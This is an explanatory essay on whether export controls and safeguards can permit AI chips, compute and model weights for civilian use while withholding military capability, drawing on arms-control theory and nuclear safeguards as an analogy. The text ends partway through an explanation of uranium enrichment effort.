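# Controlling dual-use AI inputs: permitting chips, compute and model weights while withholding military capability

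## What it means to permit an input and withhold a capability

Dual-use technologies have both civilian and military uses. A government or company that supplies one may want the recipient to have the civilian benefit but not the military capability. In the best-known attempt to arrange this, a state receives nuclear reactors and fuel, and in exchange lets inspectors check that the material stays in peaceful use. Since 2022 the United States has faced a similar problem with the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI).

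It is difficult to permit an input while withholding a capability because the same processors can do civilian and military work. Suppose a Chinese online retailer rents a thousand AI processors in a Malaysian data centre. On Monday its engineers use them to rank products by how likely each customer is to buy them. On Tuesday they load a different program and a large set of aerial photographs, and start training a model to identify armoured vehicles. The processors are the same on both days, and nobody has shipped anything across a border.

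A US export rule of November 2026 makes nearly this distinction. It requires a licence when a data centre abroad supplies Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power, but exempts "commercial recommender systems", meaning tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products, services or content. According to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, officials treat a switch from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a new transfer of the hardware, even though the hardware does not move.

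The input is the chips, computing power or trained model that a recipient needs to build or run AI. The withheld capability is the military-relevant ability that the supplier tries to deny to a recipient who is allowed to have the input.

### Chips, compute and weights

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. One widely used example is the H100. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, advertises it for training language models, running chatbots, and scientific work such as aligning DNA sequences. Compute is the computing work that chips do, whether the user owns or rents them.

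Most current AI models are neural networks, which are long chains of calculations containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training. A program runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a large amount of data. Running the finished model does not change the weights. For example, the chip takes in a photograph, does one pass of arithmetic, and outputs a label. The retailer's ranking model also needed training, so the fact that a cluster is training a model does not distinguish Tuesday's use from Monday's.

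Training a large AI model takes far more chips than running a single copy of it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of development, and notes that large-scale AI work often takes thousands of specialised chips in one data centre. By comparison, a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes, and Nvidia sells a paired version of the H100 chip with 188 gigabytes of memory for running models with up to 70 billion weights. The weights would also fit on a portable drive.

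That contrast explains why governments have concentrated on chips, even though armies ultimately want the model. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why compute is better suited to control than data, algorithms or trained models. Inspectors can detect it because large clusters take up buildings and draw a lot of power. Suppliers can deny people access to it because chips are physical objects. It can be counted, and a handful of companies dominate key steps in making it. Data, algorithms and weights are files or ideas, which people can share and still keep.

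### What each form of access gives and what the supplier can take back

A recipient can get at AI in four main ways, and they leave the supplier with very different powers afterwards.

| Form of access | What the holder can do | What the supplier can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought outright | Train and run any model for as long as the chips work | Future sales, repairs and software updates, but not the chips |
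| Rented compute | Train and run any model during the lease, and keep the weights that result | The remaining computing time, but not weights the customer has copied out |
| Downloaded weights | Run, copy and alter the model on any suitable chips | Nothing |
| Hosted access | Send requests to a model and use the answers, within the supplier's limits | All further use, but not the answers already given |

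A buyer of chips gets as much freedom as hardware can give, and the seller soon loses track of the chips. Nvidia's supporters say the company cannot track all its products after a sale, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* (November 2026). Nvidia has built software that could indicate which country a chip is operating in, but it is optional for customers. The risk is diversion, which means moving a permitted input to a forbidden user, place or purpose. Reuters reports that in March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people in an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of US technology, including servers full of Nvidia chips, to China.

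When a supplier rents out chips, they stay in its building and it can end the lease. The supplier also learns something about the customer from routine business records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists what cloud companies already record for billing and fraud detection, including the type of chip, hours of use, power draw and network traffic. These records do not include the customer's program. A customer who finishes training a model before the lease ends can also leave with the weights, and then needs only enough chips to run them.

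Developers have the least control over models whose weights they have released for download. The developer of such an open-weight model cannot recall it, and holders can retrain it, including to answer requests the developer had trained it to refuse, though they still need chips to run or retrain it. With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on its own machines and customers use the model over a network. The developer can then refuse a request, log it or close the account, but it cannot take back an answer a customer has already received.

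US export law has followed these differences only loosely. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that from 2009 until November 2026, officials held that neither renting out computing capacity nor hosting software that foreign users could not download was an export. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule that narrowed this position for chips also dropped a US control on the weights of certain advanced models.

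### How to measure the input

The rules repeatedly use two measures, one for the total amount of computation and one for its rate. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. The total number of FLOP used to train a model roughly indicates its scale. Ansari explains that the European Union's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP.

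Total processing performance, or TPP, is the US export rules' measure of how fast a chip is:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros. Without sparsity, Nvidia lists half that speed, about 989 trillion. The export measure uses the lower speed, so the H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits the chip works twice as fast, at about 1,979 trillion operations a second without sparsity, and 1,979 × 8 is also about 15,800. Multiplying by the bit length therefore keeps the rating much the same whichever of the two formats a seller quotes.

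A cluster's aggregate TPP is the sum of its chips' TPP. The November 2026 rule sets its threshold at 12,000,000, which works out to about 760 H100s. TechCrunch's figure, repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), is about 750. The retailer with a thousand H100s would exceed the threshold.

A cluster exactly at the threshold can perform 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second at 16 bits. At full speed, it would take about 154 days to reach the European figure of 10^25 FLOP. At 40% of its peak speed, which is more realistic for a large training run, it would take a little over a year. But not all military uses need a model of that size. Sastry and colleagues note that specialised systems have achieved impressive results with much less compute than the largest models, and that compute controls alone will probably not cover specialised military AI. A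 system that recognises vehicles in photographs may well be of this kind. Neither the rate nor the total depends on what the computing is for, so the retailer's cluster has the same TPP on Monday and Tuesday even if its use changes.

### Input, use and finished capability

A regime can control the input by deciding who may have chips, compute or weights. It can control the use by permitting or forbidding a transfer according to what the recipient will do with the item. Lawyers call this an end-use control, and the exception for recommender systems depends on one. Or it can control the finished capability by forbidding the weapon or system itself, however its owner obtained it.

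In practice, officials often restrict an input in order to limit a capability. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes US export rules, explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it restricts advanced chips because AI models trained on them can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance. The chips are two steps away from a military capability, since someone has to train a model on them and then use that model to build a better weapon or find a better way of using one. Both the chips and the models also support a great deal of harmless work.

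Permitting the input while withholding the capability differs from a full embargo, in which the supplier refuses the input itself. An embargo withholds the input from civilian and military work alike, so no one has to tell the two apart. But the supplier loses sales, and the recipient loses the civilian benefits and gains a strong reason to develop a substitute. US policy on chips for China has moved between the two approaches. Under the 2023 rule, officials reviewed licence applications for the restricted chips with a presumption of denial, which comes close to an embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review, with conditions, for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200.

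The bargain also differs from a ban on a weapon. States that joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines gave up the mines but kept buying and selling steel and explosives. Enforcing such a ban requires a way to find the forbidden weapon, but no one has to supervise the trade in its ingredients. A supplier of AI chips that wants to permit their use for shopping results but prevent their use for target recognition has a harder job, because it must hand over the chips and still keep some control over what the recipient does with them.

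### The argument as five premises

Ansari finds that export controls on chips rely on an ability to verify who is using a chip and for what after its sale, to detect diversion through third countries, and to stop restricted parties from getting the same compute through the cloud or by pooling weaker chips. He argues that the controls do not themselves provide any of these abilities. It is therefore useful to list everything that would have to be true for a policy to permit an input and still withhold the capability.

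1. Control: the supplier decides who gets the input. If recipients can buy, smuggle or copy it without the supplier's consent, the supplier has nothing to which it can attach a condition.
2. Separation: something observable divides the permitted use from the prohibited capability. If nothing does, the supplier can only allow both or refuse both.
3. Warning: misuse shows before the recipient has the capability in hand. If it shows only afterwards, the supplier discovers the breach when there is no longer anything to withhold.
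4. Response: the supplier can act on the warning, and will. If it lacks the means or the will, the recipient can carry on after detection as it did before.
5. Dependence: the recipient values access more than the withheld capability and cannot replace the input. If it wants the capability more, or has another source, the threat of losing access will not hold it back.

Warning and Response depend partly on timing. Let breakout time, B, be the time a recipient needs to turn permitted inputs into the withheld capability once it decides to. Let D be the time that passes before the supplier notices, and R the time the supplier then takes to decide what to do and put the decision into effect. The supplier can prevent the breakout only if D + R is less than B. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the retailer's engineers need 60 days to train their vehicle-spotting model. If the data centre notices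 on day 30 and its lawyers take another 45 days to end the lease, the lease ends on day 75, 15 days after the engineers get the weights. If the lawyers need only 20 days, the lease ends on day 50, before the training is complete.

A supplier that acts too slowly to prevent military use may still deter it. Deterrence relies on Dependence, or how much the recipient would lose if the supplier cut off access. A retailer that could rent equivalent chips elsewhere the next day would lose little more than the difference in price.

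How much the bargain depends on each premise varies with the form of access. A company that has sold its chips outright can do little to disable them, so its main threat is to withhold the next shipment, and the bargain depends on the recipient continuing to need more. A company that offers only hosted access can close an account within minutes, but it has difficulty with Separation and Warning because it has to recognise which of the many requests it receives add up to military work.

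## Whether civilian and military uses can be told apart

A supplier can permit civilian AI while withholding military AI only if there is an observable difference between them. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, describes the two as identical technologies in different settings and concludes that restricting one while permitting the other is "structurally impossible". The paper treats chemicals and nuclear material as easier cases, because industrial chemicals differ from weaponised agents and inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium.

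In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) treat separability as a matter of degree rather than something a technology either has or lacks. They argue that a second property also matters. Writers on AI have since borrowed their theory.

### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe study agreements between states to limit weapons. A state can cheat if inspectors see too little, but it won't let them in if they would see enough to learn secrets unrelated to the agreement. Two properties of a technology affect how hard it is to find a level of monitoring that avoids both problems.

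Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell whether a state is using a technology for military or civilian ends. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the technology's physical properties, whether the military and civilian versions need different production methods, how their owners deploy them, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. A 1920s battleship was easy to identify as military because it had heavy guns and armour, came from a specialised building process, and fought badly if disguised as a merchant ship. The lower the distinguishability, the more monitoring an agreement needs by spies or on-site inspectors.

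Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It depends on the range of uses and on cost, since cheap technologies spread. Higher integration makes each inspection more damaging because it reveals more unrelated information. If an agreement banned armed drones, inspectors checking that a civilian drone factory made none would also learn about the production base for every other military drone, and perhaps about the power systems of the firm's commercial models. By contrast, an inspector at a nuclear plant learns very little about the country's tanks.

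The two properties give four combinations:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects: little monitoring needed, and little lost by it. Example: long-range missiles after 1970 | Moderate prospects: inspections would expose a lot, but states can often do without them. Example: the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 |
| Hard to tell apart | Moderate prospects: intrusive inspections needed, but states can bear them. Example: nuclear technology | Worst prospects, a "dead zone": inspections needed, but too revealing to accept. Examples: cyber weapons, drones since 2006 |

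Nuclear technology is in the bottom row, which contradicts *The Tragedy of Productivity*. Vaynman and Volpe rate it as hard to distinguish on all four of their criteria, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. States could still agree on controls because nuclear technology has few uses, so letting inspectors in did them little harm elsewhere. If that is right, the similarity between civilian and military AI does not by itself rule out an agreement. But an agreement would need close inspection, which is hard for states to accept because AI has many uses.

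### What the dataset contains and what it leaves out

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have turned into weapons, or into vehicles that carry weapons, since the industrial revolution. They built the list from existing catalogues and checked it against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. Using a written codebook, they rated each technology high or low on distinguishability and on military and civilian integration. The ratings for five technologies changed over time, so they split each of those into two periods, which brought the total to 29 cases.

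In two cases, civilian and military uses were easy to distinguish and the technology had few uses. Both produced agreements. Five cases were in the "dead zone", where uses were many and hard to distinguish: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. States reached one agreement on these, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it had serious verification problems. Six cases were hard to distinguish but had few uses, and results were mixed. The remaining sixteen, mostly conventional arms, were easy to distinguish and had many uses. States limited many of these, either relying on their own intelligence services to check compliance or restricting where and when inspectors could go.

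The technologies that changed category are more informative than the totals. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides signed limits. With satellites, civilian and military uses became harder to tell apart. Once spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair it, they could also wreck it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

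These comparisons support the theory but do not isolate the effect of technology. The superpowers had also reached rough parity in missiles by the 1970s, which gave them another reason to agree. Vaynman and Volpe rated the technologies themselves and also judged whether the outcomes fitted the theory. They count the Biological Weapons Convention as support because it worked badly, although on a simpler reading their theory predicts that the convention would not exist.

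The dataset also contains no AI chips. Vaynman and Volpe excluded components, production methods, technologies that only improve other weapons, and anything that only moves or supplies troops. In an appendix they give quick ratings for some of the excluded items, and they rate both semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They argue that rival states have had little to gain from limiting such things by treaty, so including these items would have made the theory look stronger than it is. The theory therefore applies to AI chips only by analogy.

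All of the predictions hold "all else being equal", but many other factors vary, and Vaynman and Volpe set aside the balance of power, domestic politics and enforcement. Scharre and Lamberth studied past attempts at arms control in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). They treat a weapon's military value as the most important influence on whether states want to limit it. They also consider how horrible the weapon seems, whether enemies would show the same restraint, how many states must take part, and whether the agreement draws a simple line. They conclude that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, but that states might limit particular uses.

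A company that sells or rents out chips can demand more intrusive checks than a rival state could in a treaty, as long as the buyer has no other supplier. A treaty between rivals requires both sides to disarm and may require both to admit inspectors. When a company supplies chips, only the buyer has to disclose anything, and the company can refuse the next sale.

### Distinguishability can change

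Volpe had worked on half of the theory earlier, in *Dual-use Distinguishability* (2019), a *Journal of Strategic Studies* article about how 3D printing might affect suspicion between states with nuclear programmes. He argued that a new production technology may make a bomb easier to build, and may also make a bomb programme easier or harder to tell from an energy programme. If the two become harder to tell apart, peaceful states have trouble reassuring their neighbours, and states that want a bomb can more easily pass as peaceful.

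Volpe suggested that the digital records of 3D printers might make peaceful use easier to demonstrate, even though the same machine can print a reactor part or a weapon part and so seems hard to control. Printers work from digital design files, and manufacturers already fit them with sensors that report on their use. These records might not settle the matter, however. In Volpe's example, an inspector finds a file for printing a sphere of plutonium, and the company says it belongs to an experiment unrelated to weapons. Volpe had no cases to test because the industry was still at an early stage, and he presented the article as theory.

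*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how AI developers can back up their claims, similarly suggests that research might make offensive and defensive uses of AI easier to distinguish, or AI systems easier to trace and interpret. For AI, as for the printer, the files that go into the general-purpose machine are better evidence of its use than the machine itself.

### Chips, training runs, models and applications

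Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against a race to build superintelligent AI, applies their two properties and finds that arms control "for AI in general" is unlikely to succeed. A supplier can aim for narrower controls, however, by looking for differences between civilian and military uses in the chip, the training run, the trained model or the application, each of which offers different evidence.

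An observer can identify the type of chip, count the chips, and measure the building's power draw. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that keeping accounts of advanced chips could help with verification, much as accounts of uranium do. But centrifuges that make weapons-grade uranium scatter distinctive particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and chips have no obvious equivalent. As with the retailer's cluster, switching to military work only requires loading a different program, so chips rate about as badly as possible on Vaynman and Volpe's criterion of conversion speed. Ownership is the best clue, since a cluster on an air base is probably doing military work, but it is less helpful for a cluster in a commercial data centre, which may be doing any kind of work.

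A cloud company's billing records do not reveal what a training run is for. An observer needs the customer's code or data to find out. The data is the better clue, because thousands of labelled photographs of armoured vehicles are hard to explain as civilian. A customer who expects an inspection can replace the label names with numbers, such as "class 7", but the pictures would remain. The customer can also train on innocuous images in the cloud company's data centre, then finish elsewhere with fine-tuning, a short period of further training on a smaller, specialised set of examples.

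Nobody can yet reliably tell from a model's weights whether it is meant for civilian or military use. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) compare this problem with that of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside. A treaty banned only one of them, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable measurement for AI and judge that research into the inner workings of neural networks is not mature enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

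An observer with access to the model can test it instead. If the model's only possible outputs are types of tank, its purpose is clearly military. A general model may recognise both tanks and crops, and the test then shows what it can do but not what it is for. A model's failure to recognise tanks also proves little, because whoever holds the weights can fine-tune it the next day.

Physical differences between civilian and military uses reappear at the level of the application. A target recogniser on a missile sits beside a seeker and a warhead. A model that helps to direct artillery takes in data from military sensors and sends coordinates to guns. Vaynman and Volpe rate air defence systems as easy to distinguish throughout the period from 1940 to 2020, even though radar and rockets both have civilian counterparts. Their reasons are that the complete system has missile launchers, needs much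 greater precision, and operates alongside other military equipment.

Civilian and military uses of a technology can become harder to tell apart over time, as happened with drones. Vaynman and Volpe rate civilian and military drones as easy to distinguish until 2006, when US regulators issued the first commercial drone licence. After that, many civilian and military drones came to look alike and do similar work, such as patrolling or delivering a payload. Governments had agreed in 1987 to limit exports of drones above a certain range and payload, but by 2012 those limits covered only 7% of drone systems.

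A supplier may own the building that holds the chips, and it can require a customer to answer questions about a training run, but this access reveals little about military use. The clearest signs appear on a foreign army's bases and test ranges, where the supplier has no right to go.

### Crops and targets, bugs and lorries

Suppose a farm-services company trains a network on aerial photographs to identify twenty crops. Most of its weights encode features that any task of this kind needs, such as edges, textures and shadows. The final layer turns these features into the name of a crop. To make a vehicle detector, an engineer replaces the final layer with one for types of vehicle and continues training on pictures of vehicles.

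Until the engineer does this, there is nothing military to find. During the fine-tuning, anyone who saw the pictures would know the purpose, and afterwards the new model's outputs show it. The finished applications differ more. A crop survey can take hours and produces a map, while a system for aiming weapons has to find moving and camouflaged objects quickly enough to hit them. An observer can therefore tell the two uses apart in this example, but only by seeing the images, the new model or the weapon.

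A coding model that finds flaws in software is a harder case. A company can use it to find and repair flaws in its own programs, and an attacker can use it to find the same flaws and break in. The chips, training data and request to the model may be identical in both cases. Even a working demonstration of the attack has a civilian use, because firms pay specialists to break into their systems and show what went wrong. Vaynman and Volpe estimate that this market, known as penetration testing, was worth $1–2 billion in 2021, and they rate cyber weapons as hard to distinguish from civilian tools partly because of it.

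The two uses differ in whether the owner of the target system gave permission, which the code doesn't show. A supplier could ask for proof of ownership before it helps. Otherwise it has to wait for someone to misuse the flaw. When a technology is in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of possession, and they accept the drawback that a state can respond only after the damage. A supplier that did the same would give up on Warning.

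Civilian and military logistics planning may be impossible to tell apart. A program that assigns lorries to routes takes in a list of loads, destinations, vehicles and deadlines. An army could use it to supply a division with shells, listing them only as "item 4471". The model and the schedule it produces could look the same as a supermarket's. Place names might reveal the military use, but only to someone reading the data. Vaynman and Volpe leave logistics out of their dataset because it is not itself a weapon, but moving supplies faster makes an army stronger. The supplier could refuse to serve military customers or decide that this capability is not worth withholding.

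### Evidence from China and the United States

Armed forces are already adapting commercial models, though public documents vary in what they establish. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper by Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science. They had fine-tuned a 13-billion-weight version of Llama, an open-weight model from the US company Meta, on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. The result, ChatBIT, was meant to answer questions for intelligence and operational planning. Meta's terms prohibited military use. The paper is good evidence that army researchers obtained and adapted the model without permission, but not that any unit uses ChatBIT or that it works well.

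The adaptation would have needed very little compute. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per weight per token. If each record had 500 tokens, which is a guess, one pass through the data would take 6 × 13 billion weights × 50 million tokens, or 3.9 × 10^18 FLOP. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do this in under three hours, although in practice the job might need several chips for their memory. The US threshold for remote access is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Meta had already done most of the computation behind ChatBIT, for general purposes.

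In October 2025 Reuters reported that Norinco, a Chinese state-owned arms maker, had unveiled a military vehicle that ran on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its weights. Reuters also found about a dozen procurement notices from that year in which Chinese military bodies mentioned DeepSeek. The notices show what the military wanted to buy, and Norinco was promoting a product it wanted to sell, so neither shows how much the models contribute to the vehicle. Because DeepSeek is Chinese, no foreign supplier could have withheld its models.

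Much of the early American evidence is sales material. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) cite a Microsoft pitch to the Pentagon that DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, could help military computers interpret a battlefield. They also cite advertising by the contractor Primer for software that writes targeting reports from public sources. These pitches show that companies saw a military market for general models, but not that any force had used one to choose a target. Defence contractors and AI companies announced partnerships in 2024, from which Fujimoto and Benz infer that advanced commercial models will probably become part of existing military tools.

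Later evidence is stronger. By July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that US defence and intelligence agencies were using its model Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things. He was in a dispute with the Pentagon over terms of use at the time, and he did not say how well the model performed. Still, his statement is a supplier's own account of current military use, and the tasks he listed are similar to those for which companies buy the same family of models.

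### Whether general models already carry the military capability

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that policymakers have focused on the wrong risk, that AI models could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They regard that risk as hypothetical, whereas armies already use AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR). Their main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, Israeli systems that used personal data in selecting targets in Gaza. They acknowledge that none of the three is a foundation model (a general-purpose model such as the one behind ChatGPT), but treat them as a precedent for what such models might do.

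Khlaaf and colleagues argue that general models are of some use for intelligence work however much compute went into them, because companies train them on huge collections of text and images that include personal information about civilians. The same information is useful for finding and tracking people. A 2023 US order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Khlaaf and colleagues object that almost no model of the time reached that threshold, that smaller models can match larger ones, and that it would miss narrow models built for a single military task. They also argue that withholding the weights would not help much, because attackers can extract training data and some of a model's parameters by querying it over a network.

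The point about compute is persuasive, and the ChatBIT arithmetic supports it, but the point about personal data is weaker. In one of Khlaaf and colleagues' examples, a project linked smart glasses to a face-recognition service that found web pages about a stranger, and a language model then worked out the person's name and job from those pages. This suggests that a general model's military value lies more in its ability to summarise and connect whatever an agency gives it than in the personal data it was trained on. If so, removing personal data from training, as they recommend, would leave much of the capability in place. Their claim about weights also goes too far. One study they cite, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, is about taking only part of a model, which falls far short of being able to run it.

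The opposing argument is that the most specialised military systems can still be recognised as military, and *Mind the Gap* itself supports part of it. Khlaaf and colleagues say that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside the data they learned from, which is why AI companies and armed forces fine-tune commercial models on military data. Sonar recordings of submarines and radar returns from a particular aircraft are not readily available online, so armed forces have to collect them with their own sensors, and American law may already restrict the export of some such data. They then have to connect the model to a weapon and test the two together before troops rely on them. Khlaaf and colleagues note that military systems normally require traceability, a record of everything that went into their development, and that commercial models lack it. They quote the US Navy's chief information officer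 advising against commercial models for operational use, and suggest that states may decide to build separate military ones.

This reply works for a missile seeker or an air defence system. A general model is at most a starting point for these, and the remaining work takes place on ranges and in arms factories that satellites and spies can watch. The supplier also has more time, because breakout time includes training the model, collecting the data, fitting the weapon and testing it. But the supplier may still learn of the project only after the buyer has finished training the model on the supplied chips.

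The reply is much weaker for intelligence analysis. An analyst who asks a model to summarise intercepted messages, or to list everyone who visited a certain building, needs only a computer, some files and perhaps a few hours of fine-tuning. This leaves no weapon to photograph or test to watch. The files are military, but the supplier sees them only if the model runs on the supplier's machines.

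## Nuclear power without nuclear weapons

In 1946 a group of US officials and scientists considered whether countries could have nuclear energy without getting closer to nuclear weapons. Their Acheson-Lilienthal report described the two lines of work as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". According to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*, the group concluded that no country could be trusted to develop atomic power, because even a mainly peaceful programme might produce material for bombs. About thirty countries now generate nuclear electricity, but only nine have nuclear weapons.

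A nuclear bomb needs one of two materials. The first is uranium made up mostly of uranium-235, the rare form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, for either reactor fuel or bombs. The second is plutonium, which forms inside a reactor when the more common uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. A reprocessing plant dissolves the used fuel and separates the plutonium, which can go into new fuel or a bomb.

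### From an embargo to a bargain

The 1946 report proposed that an international authority manage nuclear activities worldwide. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations for the United States, added penalties that no country could veto and insisted that the United States keep its bombs until the controls worked. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. That August, Congress passed a law that effectively banned exports of nuclear material and technology, and even of data on industrial uses.

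The embargo relied on the United States being the only serious supplier, but that soon changed. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and US officials expected it to start offering other countries peaceful nuclear help. The direct threat was also growing. According to NuclearPolicy101's *Eisenhower’s Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), a government panel chaired by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer reported in January 1953 that the two powers might soon be able to cripple each other.

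In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed what became known as Atoms for Peace. Governments would give uranium to an international agency, which would store and distribute it for peaceful use. In 1954 Congress allowed nuclear exports to countries that promised not to use them for weapons, and the United States soon had cooperation agreements with more than two dozen. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but it became mainly an inspectorate rather than the uranium bank Eisenhower had described.

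US officials understood the risk. In 1955 Isidor Rabi, a physicist who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, warned that without effective international controls "even a country like India" would go into the weapons business once it had some plutonium. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States asked buyers to return used fuel and keep proper accounts but did not enforce these rules strictly. Other suppliers asked less of their buyers.

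The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, turned these separate deals into a general bargain. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and Article III requires them to accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Article IV does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, but many governments read it as covering both. On that reading, a member can legally build almost everything it needs to make bomb material, as long as it declares the plants and lets inspectors in. A member can also leave the treaty on three months' notice.

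### How nuclear safeguards work

Nuclear safeguards are the accounts and inspections that check that material stays in peaceful use. They work much like an audit of a warehouse. The IAEA divides a country's nuclear plants into areas and works out a balance for each:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors compare the operator's records with their own measurements. They weigh containers, take samples and count fuel rods, and between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

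No measurement is exact, so the balance is rarely zero, even at a plant that has diverted nothing. This matters most at large plants that handle material in bulk. A reprocessing plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's standard. Inspectors therefore draw up balances more often at such plants and watch the flow of material between balances.

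The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a standard called the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone could make a first bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms, compared with about 6 in the Nagasaki bomb. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components, and sets itself a goal for how soon it should detect that material is missing.

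| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Days to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

In the notation used earlier, D is about as long as B or longer in every row, which leaves no time for R. A state that already has separated plutonium could make weapon components before inspectors were due to detect the loss, so safeguards on such material depend on deterrence. There is more time to respond when the state has only low-enriched uranium or used fuel, which is a reason to keep countries from accumulating anything closer to a weapon.

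Accounting also covers only material that inspectors know about. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) recounts how Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. In 1983, the Central Intelligence Agency found no identifiable weapons programme and assumed that Iraq would first need a large foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was probably only a few years from a rudimentary weapon.

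In response, IAEA members agreed on a model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that adopts it reports on much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared locations, usually on 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces to test for traces of enriched uranium. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force, but the NPT does not require one.

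### Enrichment gives a line, but most of the work comes before it

Natural uranium is 0.711% uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3% to 5%, which cannot produce a nuclear explosion, while weapons designers prefer about 90%. Some research and naval reactors use much higher levels than power reactors, but ordinary power stations do not need them. An inspector can measure the level directly by testing a sample in a mass spectrometer. A supplier or a treaty can therefore permit 4% and forbid 90%.

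Enrichment percentages are a misleading guide to the effort involved. In natural uranium, about 1 atom in 140 is uranium-235, and at 4% enrichment it is 1 in 25. An enricher who could remove only the other atoms would have to remove 115 of the original 140 to reach 4%, and about 24 more to reach 90%.

In practice some uranium-235 always stays in the leftover material, known as tails. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, which depend on the amounts of feed, product and tails and on their concentrations. For each stream, a concentration x has the value

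V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Separative work is the mass of product times its value, plus the mass of tails times its value, minus the mass of feed times its value.

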